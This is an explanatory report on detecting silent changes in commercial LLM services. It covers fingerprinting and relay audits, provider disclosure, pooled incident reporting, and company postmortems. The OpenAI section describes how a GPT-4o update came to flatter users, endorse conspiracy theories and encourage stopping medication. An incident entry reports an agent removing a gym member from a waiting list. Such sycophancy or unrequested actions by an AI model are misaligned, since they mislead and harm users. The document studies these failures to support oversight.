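*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test services that return only text, using the randomness that makes testing difficult. At temperature 0, most prompts are poor detectors because one token is much more likely than the others, and a small change in the weights doesn't alter the answer. But for some prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, two or more tokens are tied for most likely. Even a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers produces only one. The paper also shows mathematically that as temperature approaches 0, the signal from a small change vanishes if one token leads but, for almost any kind of change, grows without limit if tokens are tied.

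Exact ties should almost never happen, but the limited precision of the hardware makes them common. The method, B3IT, finds them by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that give more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five of these border inputs as a reference. Each later check takes three new answers per input.

One border input gives weak evidence, because three draws from two equally likely tokens all agree a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. If the draws are independent, this happens on all five inputs about once in a thousand tests. In tests on altered versions of nine open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing method that used only text, an adapted form of model equality testing, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

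To see how widely the method would work, Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73 to 78 percent of them, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for extra reasoning tokens. They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and eight showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog accounts for one of these. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A deployer that had not read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name and received answers from the new one.

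### Behavioural fingerprints

Border inputs differ from model to model, so after each change a tester may have to search for new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. A fingerprint consists of the answers to 800 short requests. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers so that the distance between answers can be measured. For each prompt, the test compares the typical distance between answers from two fingerprints with the typical distance between answers within each one. It then adds up the results and runs a permutation test like the one above. The system takes a new fingerprint every few hours and accumulates the evidence, so a shift too small to detect in any single comparison can eventually raise an alarm.

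In controlled trials, the team secretly switched a model's family, version, serving software, number format or temperature while the monitor was running. The monitor detected every change with the next fingerprint, except a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints to detect.

The team also followed Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at several hosts. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, but at the host DeepInfra nearly every fingerprint triggered a new alarm. After an alarm in December at another host, Parasail, the company gave the researchers a rare confirmation that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed.

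Comparing hosts could help with triage. If one host drifts from all the others serving the same model, the cause probably lies with that host, while a shift at every host around the same time points to the model's provider. Leshin and colleagues publish such comparisons on the website Stability Arena, so a small deployer does not need to run its own monitor for the models the site covers. The approach works best for open-weight models because many companies serve them.

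### Auditing relays

A deployer may also buy access through a relay, a reseller that accepts requests for many models and forwards them. The relay decides where each request goes, and it can save money by using a cheaper model than the one the customer ordered. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the resellers. Eleven failed an identity check, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent correctly through Google's own service but only about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. A clinic using one of them might have wrongly concluded that Google's model was broken.

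Asking the model for its name does not confirm which model is running. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) points out that a system prompt can make it give any answer.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a cheap statistical check based on how badly language models choose at random. When asked to pick a number, letter or colour from a list, each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The auditor first asks five such questions 1,000 times each through the official service and stores the results. To audit a relay, the auditor asks it each question 50 times, for 250 requests in all, and compares the two sets of frequencies with a chi-squared test. A formula then combines the five results so that one very suspicious result can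 outweigh four unremarkable ones.

The team tested all 240 pairings of an advertised model with a different substitute, drawn from 16 current models. The substitutes were clearly distinguishable from the genuine models, even within the same family. For the four models in the team's cost analysis, the audit was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

A relay can also mix models, perhaps switching to a cheaper one when demand is high. The answer frequencies then show roughly how often it does so. Suppose the advertised model gives the number 7 in 60 percent of its answers and the substitute gives it in 20 percent. If 48 percent of the relay's answers contain a 7, about 30 percent of requests went to the substitute, because 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48. In simulations, the method estimated this share well without advance information about which substitute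 the relay used. Another auditing method, from *KBF* (2026), detected mixing in 95 percent of simulated cases when the relay diverted as few as 15 percent of requests.

An audit of this kind can fail an honest relay. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed the settings around it, for example by adding an instruction to answer in lowercase. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 percent of audits after minor changes, but DeepSeek's model passed at most 1 percent after moderate ones. A failed audit shows that the service behaves differently from the official one, but not why. A dishonest relay could also recognise the five questions and send them to the genuine model. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), earlier research by Cai and colleagues found that tests based on output alone were unreliable against subtle substitutions.

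A relay that passes an audit may still be serving the right model in a degraded state, because methods for telling models apart tend to average out variation within a single model. Zhang and colleagues add that a pass covers only the period of the test.

### Harmless changes and faults that raise no alarm

If Monday's update in the invented case changed the model's weights, an hourly log-probability check would probably have flagged it within about a day. The clinic, the insurer and the law firm could then have compared the date with their own records.

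A harmless change in serving software can set off the same alarm, and Parasail's came from a hardware replacement, so the alarm would not have shown the three companies that anything was wrong. They would have had to test their summaries to find out whether the update had damaged them. With a fault in one summary in 500, a deployer would need to check about 1,500 summaries for a 95 percent chance of finding even one error. An alarm is therefore a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it usually doesn't justify abandoning the model.

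Comparing a model's answers over time can't detect a fault that began before monitoring did, including any flaw present since the model's release, because the reference answers come from a model that already has the fault. For example, if a safety classifier has always let a certain phrasing through, every comparison will show no change.

These tests can also miss faults that affect only some requests. If a provider misconfigures the routing for long documents, a one-letter prompt never takes the faulty route. Chance can also hide a fault. If one machine in 50 is faulty and a monitor sends 24 requests a day to machines chosen at random, there is a 62 percent chance each day that no request reaches the faulty machine. Even when one does, a single odd reply would have little effect on the day's average. Deployers can add prompts that resemble their real work, at a higher cost, but some faults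 will be discovered only when users complain and somebody connects the complaints.

### What providers disclose about their changes

Because an alarm gives a date but not a cause, a deployer needs the provider to say what it changed. Abraham and Bucknall measured how much providers disclose in their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026. It covers nine companies that serve their own models and seven hosts, and uses only public documents and ordinary access to the services. The providers' average score was 44.4 percent. By points, OpenAI came first with 23 out of 37 and Meta last with 8. Some of the main results for the nine providers were:

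| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Publishes a map from aliases to snapshots | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot behind its safety results | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders verify that the evaluated model is the one served | 0 |

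Changelogs mostly cover new models and prices. Only three or four of the nine providers (the paper gives both figures) document behaviour changes in existing versions, which a deployer would want to look up after an alarm.

The last row matters when a deployer has to decide whether a provider's safety tests still apply. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not specify which dated version produced the results. Even a provider that names the version gives customers no way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it are the ones it tested. Such a check is technically possible, at least for model files. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from the files, so a customer who noted the code can later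 confirm that the files are identical.

One person scored all the providers. A co-author audited the evidence for each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. Small differences between providers therefore should not carry much weight. The finding that none of the providers offered a way to verify the served model is more reliable, because the team searched specifically for counterexamples.

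Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to log any change to system prompts, classifiers, routing and similar components within a fixed time. Such a log would let a deployer match an alarm to a cause, even when using a pinned snapshot.

Contracts may also hinder outside testing. Six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or forbid uses that help competing products, in terms that might be broad enough to cover benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under a clause of this kind, and benchmarking was among the concerns, according to press reports. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect researchers and auditors who test in good faith if they explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period.

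## Reports from users and deployers, and how they reveal a common cause

Automated tests can show that a model has changed, but the people who read its answers are often the first to learn that some are wrong. Their reports arrive one at a time from seemingly unrelated products. In the invented case, the clinic, the insurer and the law firm each found too few errors to see a pattern. Combining their counts with those of other deployers could reveal the pattern quickly, although a combined count is easy to misread.

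### What one deployer can see and what a pool can see

Suppose 5,000 deployers use the model and each checks 200 outputs a day. Errors of all kinds normally affect 2 percent of outputs, so a deployer finds about four a day. After Monday's update the rate rises to 2.5 percent, and the deployer finds about five. The daily count normally varies by about two in either direction, so no deployer has reason to be alarmed by its own count.

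The standard error measures how far an observed rate typically falls from the true rate by chance. For an error rate p and n independent outputs, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For one deployer's 200 outputs, the standard error is 0.99 percentage points, so a rise of 0.5 points is only about half a standard error. The 5,000 deployers together check a million outputs a day, which reduces the standard error to 0.014 points and makes the same rise about 36 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a daily rise of three standard errors about once in two years, and would practically never produce a rise of 36.

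A much smaller pool of 36 deployers would be enough. If they shared their counts, the rise would reach three standard errors in a day, while one deployer by itself would need about five weeks. The missing "not" alone affects one output in 500, which adds 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. That increase is 0.2 standard errors for one deployer and about 14 for the original, larger pool.

### Why the real signal is weaker

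The figure of 36 assumes that the normal error rate is exactly 2 percent, that errors are independent and that every deployer passes on every error. It falls quickly when any of these assumptions fails:

| Change to the assumptions | Rise, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| The normal rate comes from a single earlier day | 24 |
| Errors within each deployer have a correlation of 0.05 | 11 |
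| The provider hears of only 1 percent of errors | 3.5 |
| Errors across all deployers have a correlation of 0.001 | 1.1 |

Deployers have different normal error rates because some tasks are harder than others. A lease, for example, is harder to summarise than a restaurant review. Suppose half of the checked outputs come from deployers with a normal error rate of 1 percent and half from deployers with a rate of 3 percent, so the pooled rate is 2 percent. If the second group's share grows to three quarters, the pooled rate rises to 2.5 percent even though the model is the same. A provider can avoid mistaking this change for a model failure by comparing each deployer with its own past error rate, although estimating the past rates adds some uncertainty.

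Errors also come in clusters. One bad template can spoil dozens of an insurer's summaries, and a tax deadline can bring long, difficult documents to thousands of products on the same day. If the errors in m outputs have an average correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With a million outputs, even a correlation of 0.001 makes it about 32 times as large. Recruiting more deployers hardly helps, because they face the same tax deadline, but a longer record is useful because it shows how much the pooled rate normally varies from day to day.

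Selective reporting is probably the largest problem in practice. If deployers report 1 percent of errors, the provider receives about 200 reports on a normal day and 250 after the update. It would also receive 250 without the update if a news story made deployers a quarter more likely to report errors. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a raw incident count mixes people's willingness to report, the amount of use and the rate of harm per use. It recommends estimating use and harm separately, as epidemiologists do. Reporting can also fall when a fault is hard to notice, such as a missing "not" in a summary that still reads smoothly.

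Deployers that have pinned the older snapshot give the provider a comparison group. They face the same tax deadline and read the same news, but they did not receive Monday's update. If reports per thousand requests rise among deployers on the alias and stay level among those on the old snapshot, publicity and seasonal work are unlikely to explain the rise. The comparison is imperfect because deployers that pin a snapshot may also check outputs more carefully.

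### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation could collect people's reports of specific experiences with an AI system, combine them over time, and act when certain patterns appear.

Anyone the system affects may report. For a tool that writes up medical appointments, this could include patients as well as doctors.

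The administrator of a reporting scheme can be the AI system's provider, an organisation that uses the system or an outside body. A provider knows when it released each update, can gather more data and can reverse the change, but it may also ignore the findings or keep them private. A hospital can change how its staff use a tool and press the vendor for a fix. One hospital system collected clinicians' notes on mistakes by its AI scribe, and grouping the notes by topic revealed types of error that might endanger patients. A government agency or charity has little information beyond the reports, but it can apply pressure through the press or the courts. The provider is in the best position to pool reports of an upstream failure, since a hospital sees only its own, but deployers then depend on the provider being willing to investigate and tell them what it finds.

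Two US reporting systems show how much the usefulness of reports depends on what the administrator does with them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from looking at the complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them. Staff at the vaccine reporting system VAERS instead look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and they don't treat a single report as cause for action. Analysis of VAERS reports helped to show that the risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men, whereas doctors had at first noticed only that cases seemed common. An AI provider's support desk that answers and closes each ticket separately, much as the bureau handles complaints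 one by one, could miss a fault that someone would find by reading the tickets together.

Because people can report at any time, the administrator needs a test that can run continuously. If the administrator tests for a rise every day with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days is 63 percent. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. In a simple version, a score starts at 1. Each faulty output multiplies it by 1.25 (0.025 ÷ 0.02), and each correct output multiplies it by about 0.995 (0.975 ÷ 0.98). If the error rate is still 2 percent, the chance that the score ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. If the rate has just risen to 2.5 percent, the score typically reaches 1,000 after about 11,700 outputs. A single deployer in the example would need 58 days to check that many, and the full pool would need about 17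 minutes. The calculation again assumes independent errors and known rates. Dai and colleagues describe tests of more complicated hypotheses as an open technical problem.

Dai and colleagues know of no public system in mainstream use for pooling reports of AI problems. Social media has been the nearest equivalent. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users began to post examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and retweets worked as a crude form of pooling, because they showed that many people had met the same problem. People also wanted to share the examples because they were funny or shocking. Reddit threads from around the same time described users who had developed spiritual delusions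 over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but those drew no comparable public response, perhaps partly because the problem was harder to fix. Mundane errors, such as a missing word in a lease summary, are even less likely to attract wide attention on social media.

A purpose-built reporting system would have difficulties too. People may flood it with false reports, as in online "review bombing" of products, or may not know that it exists. Some groups report more readily than others. Outside administrators often rely on grants, and some have disappeared. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped Uber Eats couriers check their pay, no longer exists. Even if the analysis is good, the provider does not have to act on it. Dai and colleagues argue that only real trials can show how serious these problems are.

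### Tests that locate the cause

A rise in pooled reports shows that something is wrong but not where. A deployer can do much of the search by rerunning the same inputs and changing one component at a time. To do this, it must have saved the complete request, including its standing instructions, any documents its software fetched and the settings, as well as the model identifier, the host and the time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system details and information about tools as the key items for an investigation.

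| What the deployer changes | If the error disappears | If the error remains |
|---|---|---|
| Runs an older snapshot | The update is the likely cause | The flaw is old, or the cause lies outside the snapshot |
| Uses another host for the same snapshot | The first host is the likely cause | The cause is probably the model or the deployer's own system |
| Uses another provider's model | The first model handles these inputs worse, but may not have changed | The cause is the input, the prompt or a weakness that both models share |
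| Removes its own prompt | The prompt contributes to the error | The cause is probably the model, the host or the input |

Replaying a request once can't show whether the model changed, because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request. To look for the missing "not", the insurer could run 3,000 summaries on each snapshot, expecting about six errors from the new one and none from the old. If the snapshots were equally faulty, all six errors would come from the same snapshot only about 3 percent of the time. Software can flag summaries that drop a "not" from the source, so staff would not have to read all 6,000. A general rise in errors from 2 to 2.5 percent is far harder to confirm this way, because it takes about 14,000 outputs from each snapshot to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 percent significance level.

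Comparing an older snapshot of the model with the new one can mislead a deployer. Both may go through the same router and safety classifiers, so an error caused by a change in those components will appear on both, and the model's update history will seem irrelevant. The old snapshot may also run on different or less busy machines, so a serving fault could look like a fault in the new weights. If the provider has retired the old snapshot, the deployer can make the comparison only if another host still offers it.

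Switching hosts works only if the hosts are independent. A gateway may send both requests to the same machines, and two hosts may use the same serving software with the same bug. Hosts may also use different content filters or number formats, so a difference in their outputs does not prove that either is broken.

The result from another provider's model needs the most caution. Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer, so agreement between two models does not rule out a fault in the first. A deployer should also check that the supposed error is real, because grading defects explained nearly all the failures that 67 models seemed to share.

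The insurer had asked for briefer summaries two weeks before it noticed the problem. Removing that instruction to test whether it caused the errors also makes the model write more, and the model may drop fewer words for that reason alone. A better test is to run all four combinations of the old and new prompts with the old and new snapshots. If the new snapshot drops the word with either prompt and the old snapshot with neither, the new prompt is not the cause. If the errors appear only when the new snapshot receives the new prompt, both contribute. In that case, the insurer can restore its old prompt immediately while the provider investigates why the update made a previously harmless instruction cause errors.

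Comparing results with other deployers can show that the fault is shared, which none of these replays can do. Without sending anyone a patient's note, the clinic can share how many summaries it checked each day, how many had lost a negative, when that number rose, and which snapshot and host it was using. If errors rose from the same Monday for deployers in different industries, but only for those on the new snapshot, the update is the most likely cause.

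This comparison can go wrong too. The deployers may share another supplier, such as the company whose software extracts text from their PDFs. People also look for errors after a warning and will find some that were already there, so the problem may seem to have started that day. Rechecking stored outputs from before the warning can correct this mistake. A deployer that finds nothing may not use the model for the affected task.

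Deployers should tell the provider about a problem before all the results are in. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that a first report cover only what the reporter can reasonably supply, such as the system, how it was being used, the type and rough amount of harm, and suspected causes. The reporter marks each entry as known, estimated or unknown. Later reports carry the same identification number and add detail. Under this scheme, the clinic could report a suspected fault on the first day and send its replay results the following week.

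### Reporting a flaw to several companies

A deployer or researcher with good evidence may still not know where to send it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

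The shortest form, which OpenAI hosts with the security company Bugcrowd, has 7 fields, and the longest, from the non-profit MITRE, has 53. Short forms encourage people to report but give the recipient less information. Eight of the 12 systems have processes for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Researchers who found flaws in several companies' models often had to fill in a separate form for each company. Many researchers did not know that the forms existed. Only three of the systems accept anonymous reports. The others may discourage a deployer's employees from reporting problems that their employer would prefer to keep quiet.

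Most of the systems have a field for the model's name but no standard fields for the other details developers need. "Claude" covers several families of models, each with multiple versions and modes, and people use them through Anthropic's website, its developer service or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version, the access route and the user's location. The host and the start date would be just as useful for an upstream failure. Investigators cannot tell from a hundred reports naming only "Claude" whether the errors began with one snapshot or on one host.

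FLARE-AI is the team's attempt at a common form. It first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material, which must go to specialised authorities. The answers determine which later questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has about 30. The software turns the answers into a file that other organisations' computers can read. When the reporter names a model, the software suggests its developer, relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases as recipients. The reporter chooses which of them will receive the report, and the software sends it by email or a direct connection.

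This would save a researcher from filling in the same details many times, but it would help less in the missing-"not" case. The clinic's patients do not know which model wrote their summaries. FLARE-AI lets them answer "unknown", but the software then has no model from which to identify the developer. FLARE-AI also does not store reports centrally, which protects reporters and makes it a less attractive target for attackers, so recipients have to do any pooling themselves. Some security researchers asked for software to detect near-identical reports so that duplicates would not swamp recipients. But a sudden run of near-identical reports from unrelated deployers is the evidence of an upstream failure, so a recipient should count duplicates before setting them aside.

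Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, including from one product to another through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on the same model service. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs. When they wrote, it was a demonstration, and several organisations had committed to connecting to it.

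The design builds on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a long-established practice in software security. Someone who finds a vulnerability tells the maker privately, and the maker has time to prepare a fix before the details become public. If the vulnerability affects several companies, a neutral coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all. Coordinated flaw disclosure extends the practice to AI and covers not only security holes but also problems such as bias and unsafe advice.

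AI makes several of the steps harder. One working example is usually enough to show a software vulnerability, but a model may misbehave in one answer out of hundreds, so a reporter needs statistics. Users often cannot see which version of the model they are using. After the provider changes the model, outsiders may be unable to reproduce the flaw, even to confirm that the fix worked. In a trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, participants received a description of what a model was meant to do, submitted statistically valid evidence that it did otherwise, and could take disputes to an independent panel. The trial showed that such reports are feasible when the model's intended behaviour is written down. It dealt with a known model, so it could not show how to trace a flaw from an unfamiliar product back to the model's provider.

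### What public incident databases contain

The three main public databases of AI failures are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. They gather failures from many companies but rely mainly on news reports, which may limit their use in finding a shared cause. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took one article for each of 9,705 entries in the three databases and used a language model to extract what people and organisations did after the incident. They sorted the responses in 6,893 entries into 32 types.

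Investigations were the most common type of response in every database, appearing in 30 to 43 percent of the classified entries. Actions by courts, police or regulators, counted together, appeared in 34 to 45 percent. In 20 to 25 percent of entries, an organisation withdrew or restricted a system, and in 3 to 4 percent someone denied responsibility or avoided responding. These shares reflect what journalists could see, so they probably under-represent repairs such as retraining a model or changing its monitoring, which providers rarely announce, whereas lawsuits are public. Some entries record promises that the organisation may not have kept. The study does not show which responses worked or how long they took.

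It also does not count how often entries name the underlying model, and a good figure is hard to find elsewhere. In the cases they describe in detail, Popchanovska and colleagues name products such as ChatGPT and Bard, or refer only to "AI tools", and never give a model version. In one case, Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds, and a tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay him about C$812. They do not mention which model, if any, the chatbot ran on, although another company using the same model would want to know.

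MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, found that the developer was unknown in almost half of incidents. This is the closest available figure to how often the model is unknown, which is probably more often, since an entry can name OpenAI without saying which of its models was involved. The figure comes from an undated page that MIT has since replaced. The newer page, *How is AI harming us?*, says that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that the project has not yet systematically validated its classifications.

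Larger research projects do not fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and recorded the type of harm, who suffered it, where it arose, and which organisations provided or deployed the system. It did not add a label for a model that one company supplies as a component of another's product. It also compared 1,901 of the incidents with companies' filings to US financial regulators, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent. Without laws that compel wider reporting, the databases will continue to depend on victims, researchers and journalists, who seldom know what is inside a product.

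Record-keeping has improved. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the AI Incident Database's main fields at the time, which covered the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties but not the model. The database now has a field for "implicated systems". In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to enter the product or model when they know it, but do not require them to research it for older entries. Some recent entries name the model, such as one on the database's *AI agent system developers* page about an agent "powered by Claude Opus 4.6" that reportedly removed a gym member from a waiting list. The database also has a page for incidents that involve an *Unknown large language model*.

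Even if every record named the model, the database might not link the errors at the clinic, the insurer and the law firm. It links incidents as "variants" when they involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. These errors have the same cause, but the harms are a medication risk, a flood claim and a repair bill. Someone searching by model could still find all three if each company had known which model it was using and the errors had become public. An error that staff catch before anyone relies on it usually does not qualify as an incident, although it is as useful for detecting an upstream failure as one that causes harm.

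*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a format for reporting AI security incidents. The format records the model version, whether the weights derive from an existing model, and, if so, which model and how the developer adapted it. With that information, an investigator could connect two products that have different names but the same base model. The deployer would have to know these details, and a deployer that buys a finished product might have to ask its supplier, which might in turn have to ask the provider.

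## Model companies' own accounts of faulty updates

A model's provider knows what it changed and when, information that users and incident databases usually lack. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each publicly explained how a change on their side made an AI product behave badly. Their accounts show how faults get through testing and how long they last, but each company decides what to include.

### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

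OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed account of a bad model update. It covers the April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, which OpenAI calls sycophancy. OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from training. To update a model, OpenAI has it answer many prompts, rates the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their balance shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change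 looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback has 20 percent of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.66. At 40 percent, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training begins to favour flattery. Two changes that each shift 20 percent of the total weight to feedback could pass separate tests but cause the fault together.

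OpenAI tested the combined model with automated evaluations, safety tests and an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But the A/B test's measures included thumbs-up clicks, so it shared a bias with the new training signal. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

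Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company chose to rely on the favourable numbers and launched the update. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and user feedback for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

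OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In the longer account on 2 May, the company admitted that it had not announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. Users who noticed a difference that weekend therefore had no announcement to check. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

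### Three overlapping faults in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses the company's models to read, write and run code. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes affected Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork, and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build agents. Anthropic's API (application programming interface), which deployers' software uses to send requests directly to a model, was not affected.

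The first change was deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company raised it.

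The second was a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it can refer back to why it made an edit. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce the cost of resuming a session after a break of more than an hour by clearing old reasoning once, but the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tool. The bug probably also used up customers' allowances faster, because requests no longer matched the stored copy that would have reduced processing. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

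The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so the company told Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers unless a task needed more. Together with other prompt changes, this instruction made Claude's code worse. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

### Why the faults looked like random variation

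Until 26 March, only the lower effort setting was active. The reasoning bug then overlapped with it until 7 April and continued alone until 10 April. The current version had none of the three faults for the next six days, until the brevity instruction took effect on 16 April. Someone who had manually chosen high effort and never left a session idle could have noticed no problem before that date. A colleague with other habits might have had worse results for five weeks, then recovered just before the first person's work got worse.

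Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. In a hypothetical case, 2 percent of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and a bug doubles that rate in the one session out of ten that has been idle for an hour. The overall rate rises only to 2.2 percent, but comparing the idle sessions with the others would show 4 percent against 2. The provider can easily make that comparison, but only once it suspects a change to idle sessions.

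Tests failed to stop the three changes for different reasons. Anthropic had measured a small loss of quality from the change to reasoning effort but misjudged how much users would mind. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, partly because it appeared only after a long break. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

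The brevity instruction had passed weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a model solves 80 percent of tasks and a change reduces this to 77 percent, a tester must run about 2,900 tasks on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testing both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number.

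Users supplied evidence that the tests had not. Anthropic credited people who sent reports from inside Claude Code or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, more recorded activity than most deployers would have. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing immediately. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the company's explanation does not confirm all her claims, but that the symptoms closely fit the three causes.

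In response to these failures, Anthropic plans to move more of its staff to the same version as the public, run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality. The company also reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the related code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

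### Complaints about Anthropic's response

Many users were as angry about Anthropic's response as about the faults in Claude Code. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Executives later said that Anthropic had made changes to reduce delays and respond to feedback, and had listed them in its public changelog. Anthropic gave a full explanation on 23 April, and some users said they had felt "gaslit" until then. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, complained that such responses make people question the quality of their own work.

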